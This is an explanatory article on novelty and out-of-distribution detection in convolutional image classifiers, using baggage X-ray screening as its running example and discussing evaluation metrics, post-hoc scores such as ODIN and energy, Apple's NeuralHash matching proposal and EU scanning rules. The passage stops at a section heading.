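# Novelty detection in convolutional networks and its use for flagging unfamiliar or manipulated images in scanning systems

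## Novelty detection and the convolutional network

Novelty detection identifies inputs that do not resemble the data a system learned from. Most image classifiers rely on the closed-world assumption that every image they receive in use comes from the same distribution as their training images. When this assumption fails, a classifier can assign an object of an unknown class to a known class with high confidence (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021, in the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*). A novelty detector works alongside the classifier, picking out such images and sending them to a person or a second check.

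Baggage screening is a natural use for a novelty detector. A network can search X-ray images of bags for weapons, but nobody can collect training images of every object a passenger might pack. For example, a classifier might have four classes (handgun, knife, scissors, and "clear" for bags with nothing prohibited in them) and no stun guns in its training images. Its response to the first bag containing a stun gun depends on how the network gets from an image to a class.

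### From pixels to probabilities

The X-ray image enters the network as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. In the first layer, small filters slide across this grid. Each filter is a patch of adjustable weights, often three by three, and at every position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. A filter with suitable weights produces large sums along the edge of a blade and small sums elsewhere. The network then applies a simple function, most often ReLU, which replaces every negative sum with zero. Each later layer runs its own filters over the results of the previous one, and so responds to larger and more specific arrangements of edges and shades. Pooling steps between layers shrink the grids by keeping only the average or maximum of neighbouring values. The final result is the feature vector, a list of typically some hundreds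 or a few thousand numbers that represents the whole image.

From the feature vector the last layer computes one number for each class, a weighted sum plus an offset. These numbers are the logits. The softmax formula turns them into probabilities: with logits z₁ to z_K for K classes, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose the classifier gives a bag logits of 1.0 for handgun, 4.0 for knife, 2.0 for scissors and 0.5 for clear. Their exponentials are about 2.7, 54.6, 7.4 and 1.6, and the unrounded values add up to about 66.4. Dividing each by the total gives 4.1%, 82.3%, 11.1% and 2.5%, so the classifier labels the bag "knife" with 82.3% confidence.

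Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct label on the training images, and does not account for any other images. Because the formula makes the four probabilities sum to one, the network must label the stun gun as a handgun, a knife, scissors or clear, and the largest probability can never fall below 25%. The class "clear" is not a safe default for unfamiliar objects, because the network learned it from ordinary luggage and a stun gun labelled "clear" passes without further inspection.

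Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, which would have helped detect novelty, because it depends only on the differences between them. Subtracting 10 from all four logits in the example leaves the probability of "knife" at 82.3%, although support for every class is now much weaker.

### Confidence far from the training data

Networks rarely split their probability almost evenly between the classes when shown a strange image. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, explained that the exponential grows so fast that small additions to a logit change the probabilities a great deal. They fed random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits and measured an average confidence of 91%. That network had no convolutional layers, but they also trained a convolutional one on CIFAR-10, a standard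 set of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Its confidence averaged 72% on pictures of scenes and 77% on noise, where an even split would have given 10%.

Two years later, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, made a similar measurement on another CIFAR-10 network. Its average confidence was 80.0% on photographs of house numbers and 82.5% on noise, compared with 94.9% on its own test images. So confidence drops on unfamiliar images, but by much less than it should. The earliest detectors for deep networks exploited this drop by using the largest softmax probability as their signal.

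These are old measurements on small images, and newer networks will give different figures, but the main result of Hein and colleagues is a theorem, which still holds. A network with ReLU divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the pixel values plus a constant. Convolutions, pooling and the shortcut connections of residual networks do not change this. If all the pixel values of almost any image are multiplied by a growing factor, the image eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From that point on, the logits change linearly with the factor, each at its own rate, so the gap between the largest and the rest widens without limit and the confidence approaches 100%. In the baggage example, doubling the four logits raises the confidence for "knife"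 from 82.3% to 97.9%, and tripling them raises it to 99.7%. The theorem requires that no two classes share the same linear function within a region, a condition that a normally trained network will hardly ever violate.

Pixel values have a maximum, however, so real images cannot be scaled up without limit, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem therefore does not directly apply to them. To test how much protection this limit gives, they scaled up random noise until the CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1, and then clipped the pixel values to the permitted range. The network still gave 99.9% of these images a confidence above 95%. Scaling by this much pushes most pixels to the maximum, so the test is more relevant to saturated images, such as a faulty sensor might produce, than to unusual luggage.

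The fault comes from the architecture, since other designs behave differently. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose logits depend on the distance from stored training points, approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) corrects this in ReLU networks by adding a class that comes to dominate the original ones as the input moves away from the data. Neither result establishes how a network treats a bag containing a stun gun, which has to be tested by experiment. Such a bag is not "far away" in the sense of these theorems, because it comes from the same scanner, has ordinary pixel values and consists mostly of clothes and toiletries.

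### A score and a threshold

A classifier that cannot answer "none of these" needs a separate detector to flag unfamiliar images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, gives the usual form of such a detector as a two-part rule. A function S computes a novelty score for each image x, and the detector flags the image if S(x) is at or above a threshold λ. One possible score is one minus the largest softmax probability, by which the knife bag described above would score 0.177. How well the detector tells familiar images from unfamiliar ones depends on S. The threshold determines how many alarms it raises, and the best value depends on the application.

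Ten bags are enough to show how researchers measure the result. Let five familiar bags have novelty scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.75. The last is an ordinary but very densely packed suitcase. Let five unfamiliar bags score 0.30, 0.50, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95. The false-alarm rate is the share of familiar bags that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of unfamiliar bags that it flags. Both fall as the threshold rises:

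| Threshold | Familiar bags flagged | False-alarm rate | Unfamiliar bags flagged | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| 0.40 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| 0.78 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC is also the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one. With five bags of each kind, there are 25 pairs to compare. The unfamiliar bag at 0.30 scores higher than three familiar bags, those at 0.50 and 0.60 score higher than four each, and those at 0.80 and 0.95 score higher than all five. The unfamiliar bag therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

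Almost every paper reports the AUROC because it does not require researchers to choose a threshold. This makes it less useful to an operator, who has to choose one. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a rough scale, which they called debatable, that rates 80% to 90% as good. The toy detector scores in that range, but to catch all five unfamiliar bags it must also flag two in five familiar bags. The AUROC also does not depend on how rare unfamiliar images are, so it cannot show what share of alarms will be genuine. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), where precision is the share of "positive" verdicts that are correct. The AUPR changes with the mix of images in the test.

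### The two meanings of FPR95

Papers often also report FPR95, or FPR@95, which is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. This definition leaves open which images count as positive, and papers differ on this.

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats unfamiliar images as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of familiar images that raise a false alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats familiar images as positive instead, so its FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold lets 95% of the familiar ones pass. In the terms used for the ten bags, the 2018 figure is a false-alarm rate at a fixed detection rate, and the 2017 figure is a miss rate at a fixed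 false-alarm rate of 5%.

The two readings of FPR95 can differ widely for the same detector. With only five familiar and five unfamiliar bags, reaching 95% of either group requires all five. On the first reading, catching every unfamiliar bag requires a threshold of 0.30, which also flags the familiar bags at 0.35 and 0.75, so FPR95 is 40%. On the second, letting every familiar bag pass requires a threshold just above 0.75, which also passes the unfamiliar bags at 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60, so FPR95 is 60%.

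In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) found that papers on the subject cite one another and switch between the two calculations without saying so. They proposed separate names, FPR95-OOD and FPR95-ID, depending on whether unfamiliar (out-of-distribution, or OOD) or familiar (in-distribution, or ID) images count as positive. The OpenOOD benchmark has also changed its convention. Its first version, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *OpenOOD*, counts familiar images as positive for the AUROC and the AUPR, while version 1.5 counts unfamiliar ones as positive. Software libraries differ too, with pytorch-ood labelling unfamiliar images as positive (*Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*) and detectors labelling familiar ones as positive.

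The proposal has not ended the confusion. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines FPR95 as the share of unfamiliar images mistaken for familiar ones, but then describes it as a measure of false alarms, although an unfamiliar image that passes as familiar raises no alarm. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses the 2017 definition under the unqualified name.

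For a scanner, the 2018 definition measures workload, as the share of ordinary bags staff must open to catch 95% of the novelties. The 2017 definition measures security, as the share of novelties that get through when 5% of ordinary bags trigger an alarm. An operator can set the 2017 threshold from familiar images alone, but the 2018 threshold requires a representative set of unfamiliar images, which the operator lacks. Anyone comparing two published FPR95 values should therefore check which definition each one uses. The AUROC avoids this problem because it stays the same when the positive class is swapped and the sign of the scores is reversed.

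### New content and changed appearance

Someone has to sort the test images into familiar and unfamiliar before any of these rates can be calculated, and an image can differ from the training distribution in more than one way. The stun gun is an example of semantic shift, where an object belongs to none of the classes in the training data. A kitchen knife scanned on another manufacturer's machine, which renders metal darker than the machine behind the training images did, is an example of covariate shift, where the class is in the training data but the object looks different in the image.

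Most detection research focuses on new content and leaves changes in appearance to the classifier. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a blurry photograph of a dog, which a good system should still recognise as a dog. In what they call full-spectrum detection, such altered images count as familiar in the test, so flagging them is a false alarm. In their survey, Yang and colleagues make an exception for high-risk work such as medical image classification, where a system may have to refuse every image that deviates from the training distribution in any respect. They also class adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to mislead a network, as changes in appearance. A detector for new content may therefore not react to a doctored image of a knife, because the image still shows a knife.

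### Five names for neighbouring problems

Separate research communities worked on these questions and used different terms for them. Yang and colleagues date the term "out-of-distribution detection" to 2017, and their survey places it in one framework with four older terms. They distinguish the five by whether the task is to find new content or changed appearance, whether the familiar data form one class or several, whether the system must also classify familiar inputs, and whether there is a separate training stage.

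| Name | Familiar data | What the system flags | Also classifies familiar inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | "Normal" examples, treated as a single whole | Changed appearance (the "sensory" branch) or new content (the "semantic" branch) | No |
| Novelty detection | One class or several | New content | No |
| Open-set recognition | Several classes | New content | Yes |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Usually several classes | New content in most work | Yes, as a rule |
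| Outlier detection | The majority of a given collection, with no separate training stage | Whatever stands apart from the majority | No |

In baggage screening, a system does anomaly detection if it learns only from harmless bags and reports any departure from them. Searching an archive of old scans for mislabelled images before training is outlier detection. The four-class scanner must still tell knives from handguns while catching the stun gun, so its task is open-set recognition or out-of-distribution detection. Under the strict definitions, this task is not novelty detection, but the survey notes that researchers use several of these names interchangeably.

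Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection differ mainly in how researchers build their tests. In open-set recognition, they split one dataset, training the network on some classes and holding back the others as unknown. In out-of-distribution detection, they train on a whole dataset and take the unfamiliar images from elsewhere. They can also use extra unfamiliar images during training, which is discouraged in open-set recognition.

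Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, revised the framework after the arrival of models such as CLIP, which learn from images together with text. In the survey's 2024 preprint, they counted papers in leading venues that applied such models to the five problems. By June 2024 they had found 13 on out-of-distribution detection, six on the sensory branch of anomaly detection, and none on open-set recognition, which they regard as absorbed into the harder tests of out-of-distribution detection. They call both outlier detection and novelty detection in the strict sense inactive, the latter partly because scores on its usual one-class tests had reached about 99%. The count measures research activity with vision-language models only and does not show which problems have been solved. Open-set recognition has also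 not fully merged with out-of-distribution detection. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, still treat them as distinct sub-fields, the two largest in the area, and test the methods of each on the benchmarks of the other.

The revision also changes what "unfamiliar" means. CLIP was trained on so many images that its training distribution no longer usefully separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, so an image counts as unfamiliar if it fits none of the class names the user supplies. The older definition, based on the training distribution, still works for a convolutional network with a fixed set of training images.

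### Near and far novelty

Some unfamiliar images are harder to tell from familiar ones than others. A box cutter is near novelty for the four-class scanner, because its blade and handle closely resemble the knives in the training data. A live tortoise in a holdall is far novelty, because nothing in the training classes looks like it. Detectors generally do better on far novelty, so an average over both can hide a weakness on near novelty, the objects an inspector most wants to find.

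The boundary between near and far novelty depends on the definition used. In the first version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues define near novelty as new content without an obvious change of style, and far novelty as new content with such a change. By that rule the tortoise would be near, because it comes from the same scanner as everything else. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues use content and resemblance, so other pictures of objects count as near and digits, textures and scenes count as far. ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, is too varied for this, so they group its test sets by how well existing detectors perform on them. The finding that near novelty is harder on ImageNet therefore follows from how they grouped the test sets.

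## Deciding what the scanner should flag

A high novelty score means only that a scan differs from the training images. Before choosing a formula for the score, the operator of the baggage scanner has to decide which differences should trigger an alarm and what staff should do about each. The stun gun is an unfamiliar input, and so is the kitchen knife scanned on another manufacturer's machine. Opening the bag is the right response to the stun gun, but it does nothing about the machine that produced the image of the knife.

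The alarm also needs a fixed meaning. A "knife" label gives the officer a specific object to look for, but a novelty alarm means only that the classifier's label for the bag is unreliable. The officer should then disregard the label, even if it is "clear", and read the scan as if there were no classifier.

### Four kinds of unfamiliar scan

Operators want a novelty detector to flag objects that the network was not trained on in otherwise ordinary scans. An officer should examine the flagged scan and open the bag if the object remains unidentified. The scan should then go into the next round of training with a correct label. Once the network has learned a class such as stun guns, the classifier handles those objects and the novelty detector no longer needs to flag them.

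A scan from a new or faulty machine calls for a technician. The bag is probably as harmless as any other, and the next bag through the same machine will look wrong too. Staff can send the bag through another lane, but a rise in scores across a hundred consecutive bags in one lane, with the other lanes unchanged, is more useful evidence. It points to the equipment, whereas one high score can have any cause. Nobody should rely on any label from that lane until the technician has found the fault. An operator knows in advance when a machine will be new, and can run ordinary bags through it and compare their scores before putting it into service.

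Rare but harmless items are harder to handle. Suppose a passenger packs a beekeeper's smoker, a metal can with bellows and a spout, and no training image contained one. The novelty score cannot separate the smoker from the stun gun, because both score high for being absent from the training images and the score does not measure danger. A researcher who had put smokers among the unfamiliar test images would count this alarm as a detection, but the officer who opens the bag would call it a false alarm. It is also unclear whether the smoker is unfamiliar at all. If a few smokers pass through the airport every year, they belong to the population from which the training images came, and so count as familiar although the network has never processed one. The sensible response is to look quickly at the screen, search the bag only if doubt remains, and add the image to the training set under the class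 "clear", which helps with later smokers but not with other rare items.

The last kind is the manipulated image, which a novelty detector may miss entirely. If staff suspect tampering, searching the bag deals with its contents but does not stop the culprit from trying again. They should also keep the original file, scan the bag on a separate machine and inform whoever investigates security breaches. If the two scans show different contents, that is more direct evidence of a doctored file than any novelty score.

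All four causes raise the same score, so a person has to tell them apart. The officer looks at the scan first because this takes little effort and is often enough to distinguish a degraded image from a clear image of something strange. The software can help by keeping a running average of the scores for each lane.

### Inspection and matching

An inspection scanner, such as a baggage X-ray, examines every image for dangerous or abnormal content. Novelty is informative in baggage screening because most bags resemble earlier ones. A matching scanner instead compares each image with a list of known images and reports those that appear on it.

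Online services use matching scanners to find images of child sexual abuse. *Bugs in our pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement. An organisation with legal permission to keep these images, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, computes a short fingerprint of each one, called a hash. The service receives the list of hashes and checks the hash of every image users upload against it. Suspected matches can go to human reviewers. The service never has to hold the illegal images themselves, which would be an offence in many countries.

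Such a system aims to recognise listed images, because almost every harmless image is new to it. A user's photo of last night's dinner, for example, won't match anything on the list. Novelty is therefore not evidence of guilt, and flagging unlisted images would report practically every user on the first day.

Some services want to find illegal images that nobody has listed yet. Abelson and colleagues point out that a trained classifier can do this by detecting completely new images of the type it was trained on. This is still not novelty detection, because the individual picture is new but its class is in the training data. The same is true when a scanner trained to detect knives flags a knife that was not in its training images.

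### Apple's NeuralHash proposal

In August 2021 Apple announced a matching scanner for photographs that users back up from their devices to its online storage service, iCloud. The technical blog Educated Guesswork explains the design in *Overview of Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). The scanner is built around NeuralHash, a convolutional network that reduces a photograph to a short string of bits, called a hash. Apple wanted two versions of one picture, for example in colour and in black and white, to receive the same hash, and different pictures to receive different hashes with very high probability. Such a hash is called a perceptual hash. In the terms used for baggage, it should ignore changed appearance and respond only to content.

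The comparison takes several steps, most of them there for privacy:

1. Apple places an encrypted table of listed hashes on every device.
2. Before a photograph goes to iCloud, the device computes its hash, combines the hash with the corresponding entry in the table, and uploads the result alongside the photograph as an encrypted "voucher". Nothing on the device shows whether the photograph matched.
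3. Apple's servers can open the outer layer of a voucher only if the photograph's hash is on the list.
4. Each matching voucher contains one share of a key to the inner layer, which holds the hash and a "visual derivative", probably a small version of the picture. Apple can reconstruct the key only after it has collected a set number of shares from the same account.

Devices would also send dummy vouchers that open but contain no valid share, so that Apple could not simply count the matches of an account below the threshold. Apple stated in its *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary* that it could not interpret any voucher's contents until the account crossed the threshold. It set the threshold at 30 matches, which it confirmed in a media briefing, according to iMore's *Apple shares a security threat review for its new CSAM detection feature*.

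Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* summarises how Apple arrived at the threshold of 30. Apple measured a false-match rate of 3 in 100 million photographs, but assumed a rate of 1 in a million to be safe. It also assumed a photo library larger than that of any existing iCloud user. It then calculated the threshold that such an account would have at most a 1 in a trillion chance of crossing by accident.

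The blog post does not work out the size of the assumed library, but the other figures determine it. With N photographs and a false-match rate p, the expected number of false matches is λ = Np. If the matches occur independently, the chance of at least 30 is very nearly

P(30 or more) = Σ e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!, summed over k = 30, 31, 32, …

This probability is 1 in a trillion when λ is about 5.8, which corresponds to a library of about 5.8 million photographs at one false match per million. If Apple had reported accounts after a single match, nearly every account of that size would have triggered a report under the assumed rate. Even a library of 10,000 photographs would have had a 1% chance of a false report, or 0.03% at the measured rate. Requiring 30 matches makes the chance of an accidental report negligible, but an account with 29 listed images stays below the threshold. A baggage scanner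 has to act on the first stun gun, so it can wait for repeated alarms only when they are used to check whether a machine has gone wrong.

The calculation covers accidental matches but not deliberate ones. Apple had already included a version of NeuralHash in its operating systems, and a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar reverse-engineered it. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* recounts how Cory Cornelius then used that work to construct a collision, a pair of images that look nothing alike but have the same hash. The danger is that an attacker could send an innocent person harmless-looking pictures whose hashes are on the list.

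Apple had three defences against this. It kept the listed hashes secret, it planned to check every apparent match with a second, secret perceptual hash on its own servers, and human reviewers would look at the remaining matches before Apple reported anyone. The blog's author found the collision unsurprising and thought it changed little, but was less sure about the second hash. It helps only if two images that collide under NeuralHash are unlikely to collide under the second hash too, and Apple had published no figures on that. Human review is the strongest of the three defences, if there are few enough cases for people to handle.

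A matching scanner can have its own version of the new-machine problem. Ygvar also found that different Apple devices can compute slightly different hashes for the same picture, because small rounding differences accumulate over the network's more than 200 layers. The system requires an exact match, so Apple would have had to make all devices compute the same hash or list every variant.

What a match means depends entirely on who compiles the list, because the software would work the same way for any set of pictures. Apple promised to include only hashes that at least two child-safety organisations in separate jurisdictions had supplied. Educated Guesswork objected that two governments could agree to add each other's entries. Abelson and colleagues, fourteen computer scientists and security specialists, raised the same worry about scanning on users' devices in general. They concluded that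 no such design gives police substantial benefits without serious risk to law-abiding people. They also wrote that Apple appeared to have withdrawn from the most ambitious parts of its plan.

### Why a novelty alarm does not find altered copies

Hash matching can miss a copy of a listed image if the copy has been altered enough to change its hash. A novelty detector would not reliably catch such copies, because they are absent from the list just as innocent photographs are. A slightly altered copy looks like an ordinary picture, so there is nothing unusual to detect. The detector may flag an obviously altered copy, but it may also flag collages, screenshots and heavily filtered holiday pictures, and the alarm does not link the copy to any image on the list.

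The missing information is how close the picture is to one particular listed image. A novelty score can't supply this because it measures distance from a whole population of images. The matching itself has to change, using either a hash that tolerates more change or a rule that accepts near matches. Both make false matches more likely. NeuralHash appears to produce 96 bits, and an exact match accepts one string of bits for each listed image. A rule that allowed up to two differing bits would accept 1 + 96 + 4,560 = 4,657 strings for each, and some of these would belong to unrelated photographs. Setting a novelty threshold involves a similar trade-off, but the threshold applies to distance from the training images rather than closeness to the list.

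### European rules on known and new images

European Union law distinguishes between searching for known material and searching for previously unidentified material, but as of early December 2026 only in temporary rules. An earlier exemption from privacy law that let messaging and webmail providers scan voluntarily lapsed on 3 April 2026. Member states approved a replacement on 23 July, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026), and it applies until 3 April 2028, as The Brussels Times' *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection* reported. The replacement, the European Parliament and Council's *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), keeps scanning voluntary and excludes end-to-end encrypted communications. It permits both kinds of search, but a person must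 confirm previously unidentified material before the provider reports it. Not every match with known material needs this confirmation, although the regulation requires human oversight of the whole process.

Negotiators had not agreed on a permanent law by 2 December and expected to hold their final session on 8 December, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control*. Parliament wanted to limit searches to known material, individual users and cases with a judge's approval, according to the German report *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. The Council presidency had proposed making the voluntary scheme permanent and adding search orders for both known and new material, according to a summary of heise online's *Chat scanning*. In an open letter quoted by TechRadar, more than 600 scientists opposed indiscriminate scanning. They argued that hash matching is less accurate than its proponents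 claim, and that nobody can currently build a reliable detector for new material with error rates below "a few percent". The Internet Watch Foundation's chief technology officer had earlier dismissed such objections as misconceptions. If the scientists are right, a detector for new material might wrongly flag 2% of harmless pictures, or 20,000 in every million, whereas Apple cautiously assumed that NeuralHash would wrongly flag one in a million.

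### A specification for the baggage scanner

The European requirement that a person confirm unlisted material also suits the baggage scanner. A novelty alarm should prompt a person to examine the scan and should never by itself count as a finding against the passenger.

Officers open any bag that the classifier labels handgun, knife or scissors, so a box cutter that it mistakes for a knife gets searched even without a novelty detector. The detector's alarm changes the outcome mainly for unfamiliar bags that the classifier would have cleared. The operator should judge the detector on these bags, because a detector that flagged only stun guns already labelled "handgun" could have a respectable detection rate and still add almost nothing to security.

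| Scan | Novelty alarm? | Who receives it | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object absent from the training images, bag labelled "clear" | Yes | Officer at the lane, before the bag leaves the belt | Examine the scan, open the bag if the object remains unidentified, label the scan for training |
| Rare harmless item | Accepted as a cost | Officer at the lane | Clear on screen where possible, add the scan to the class "clear" |
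| Ordinary contents in an unusual arrangement, or packed very densely | No | Nobody | None, unless the classifier reports a weapon |
| Slightly different rendering of ordinary contents | No, for a single bag | Nobody | Keep the score in the lane's running average |
| Sustained rise in scores from one machine | Yes, for the machine | Technician and shift supervisor | Stop relying on the classifier in that lane, send bags to another, find the fault |
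| Suspected manipulation | Yes, if the detector reacts | Officer and security investigator | Keep the file, scan again on a separate machine, search the bag |

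## Scoring an image from the classifier's outputs

The baggage classifier already computes four logits for every bag, and the novelty scores that need the least computation are formulas applied to those logits. Researchers call these detectors post-hoc because they use a trained classifier without changing its weights. An operator can add one to a machine in service without retraining the classifier or changing the labels it assigns.

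### Maximum softmax probability

The simplest of these scores is the one that gave the knife bag 0.177, one minus the largest softmax probability:

S(x) = 1 − max p_k

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline for later methods to beat. This score adds practically no computation. The probabilities don't need to be accurate, as long as they are usually higher for familiar images. Their CIFAR-10 network was far too confident about pictures of scenes, yet the AUROC for separating those pictures from CIFAR-10 test images was 95%. A network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, reached 91% on scenes and 88% on noise.

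The score also rises when the classifier mislabels a familiar kind of image. On CIFAR-10, it separated misclassified photographs from correctly classified ones with an AUROC of 93%. This is somewhat useful in baggage screening, since a pair of folded scissors that resembles a knife deserves a second look too. But it also means that some alarms are for familiar bags that fall between two classes.

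### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant built on this score in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. Their method, ODIN, alters both the softmax formula and the image. In the formula, it divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature:

p_k(T) = exp(z_k/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

With T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. With T = 1000, the earlier knife bag with logits of 1.0, 4.0, 2.0 and 0.5 gets a top probability of 25.05% instead of 82.3%. That is almost an even split, but only the order of the scores matters. For large T, exp(z/T) is very nearly 1 + z/T, and the top probability becomes

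p_max(T) ≈ (1/K) × (1 + (z_max − z̄)/T)

where z̄ is the average of the K logits. A high temperature therefore ranks images by how far the top logit lies above the average logit, whereas the ordinary softmax ranks them mostly by how far it lies above its closest rival.

ODIN then moves every pixel value by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the top probability:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log p_max(x; T))

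The network processes the adjusted image x̃, and the novelty score is 1 − p_max(x̃; T). The adjustment should raise the top probability of familiar images more than that of unfamiliar ones, widening the gap between them. Computing the direction for each pixel takes a backward pass through the network, so each bag needs two forward passes and one backward pass instead of a single forward pass.

The reported tests used two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped ImageNet pictures as the unfamiliar images. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the share of unfamiliar images that passed fell from 34.7% to 4.3% with a DenseNet and from 38.9% to 23.4% with a Wide ResNet.

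These figures depend on tuning that a scanner operator could not copy. For each unfamiliar test set, Liang and his co-authors held back 1,000 images and chose T and ε to minimise the misses on them. They report that the choice of tuning images appears to be unimportant. However, *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that the procedure produces a separate ε for every kind of novelty in the benchmark. That paper modifies the search so that it needs no unfamiliar images. The reasoning behind the pixel adjustment is also in doubt. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (2022), Dietterich and Guyer write that they did not observe the supposed difference between familiar and unfamiliar images in their experiments, and that ODIN's designers had presented no direct evidence for it.

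### Maximum logit and energy

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, and two equally cheap scores keep it. One is the largest logit with its sign reversed:

S(x) = −max z_k

Vaze and colleagues found in *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) that this score, read from a well-trained classifier, matches methods designed specially for unknown classes. The other is the energy, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, took from statistical physics:

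E(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The sum inside the logarithm is the denominator of the softmax formula. An image with strong support for at least one class has a large sum and therefore a low energy, so higher energy means a less familiar image.

If a classifier with three classes outputs logits of 8, 2 and 1 for an image, their exponentials are about 2,981, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to about 2,991. The top probability is 2,981/2,991, or 0.997, and the energy is −log 2,991, or −8.0. The table compares this image with two others.

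| Logits | Top probability | Softmax score | Maximum-logit score | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 1 | 0.997 | 0.003 | −8 | −8.0 |
| 3, −3, −4 | 0.997 | 0.003 | −3 | −3.0 |
| 3, 3, −4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −3 | −3.7 |

Each logit in the second row is 5 lower than in the first. Adding any constant c to all the logits multiplies every exponential by exp(c). This factor cancels in the softmax formula, but it lowers the energy by c, because −log(exp(c) × sum) equals the old energy minus c. Lowering every logit by 5 therefore raises the energy by 5. In a real example of this pattern from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.2 and −7.1.

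In the third row two classes tie. The softmax score is high because the classifier's answer is ambiguous, but the energy is lower than in the second row because it adds up the support for both classes. Energy is therefore a poor measure of ambiguity. It lies between −z_max and −z_max − log K, so with the baggage scanner's four classes it differs from the maximum-logit score by at most 1.4, and it matters little which of the two scores is used. With 1,000 classes the difference can reach 6.9.

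In Dietterich and Guyer's networks, the weights connecting each feature to the classes added up to almost zero. They attribute this to small starting weights and a penalty on large weights during training. The logits of every image then have nearly the same average, so two images cannot differ by a constant alone, as the first two rows do. Maximum logit still orders images differently from softmax in such a network, because it depends on how far the largest logit is above the average, not above the second-largest logit. The order is almost the same as ODIN's at high temperature without the pixel adjustment.

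Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with the density of the training data, so that common kinds of image get low energy and rare kinds get high energy. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the usual loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding any constant to all of an image's logits would change its energy without affecting the loss. The argument for using energy therefore has to be based on how well it performs.

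Energy cut the average miss rate at 5% false alarms from 51.0% to 33.0% on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with textures, house numbers and four sets of scenes as the unfamiliar images. ODIN reached 35.7%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and on textures it fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. The CIFAR-100 network did much worse, with its miss rate falling only from 80.4% to 73.6%. Energy needs no tuning, since raising its temperature above 1 only made it worse.

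### OpenMax

An earlier method, OpenMax, tried to give the classifier the missing answer "none of these". Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, observed that the logits of a familiar image follow a pattern across classes. For example, an image of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits of other sharks and of whales. For each class, OpenMax stores the average logits of the correctly classified training images and fits a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the 20 largest distances from that average.

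OpenMax measures a new image's distance from the stored average of each of the ten highest-scoring classes. The more extreme the distance, the more it reduces that class's logit. It adds the total amount removed to the logit of an extra class, "unknown". It then applies softmax to all the classes, including "unknown", and rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is too low.

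Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax with AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, on 80,000 images: 50,000 from familiar classes, 15,000 from 360 classes outside the training data, and 15,000 "fooling" images that other researchers had generated to produce high confidence. OpenMax classified 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, or 4.3% of the total. Some of that gain came from the fooling images, which have little relevance to baggage scanning. They also found that OpenMax is unlikely to reject new classes that closely resemble known ones. A baggage classifier with four logits would give OpenMax a much less detailed pattern to compare than the 1,000 logits of an ImageNet network.

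### Reshaping the features before scoring

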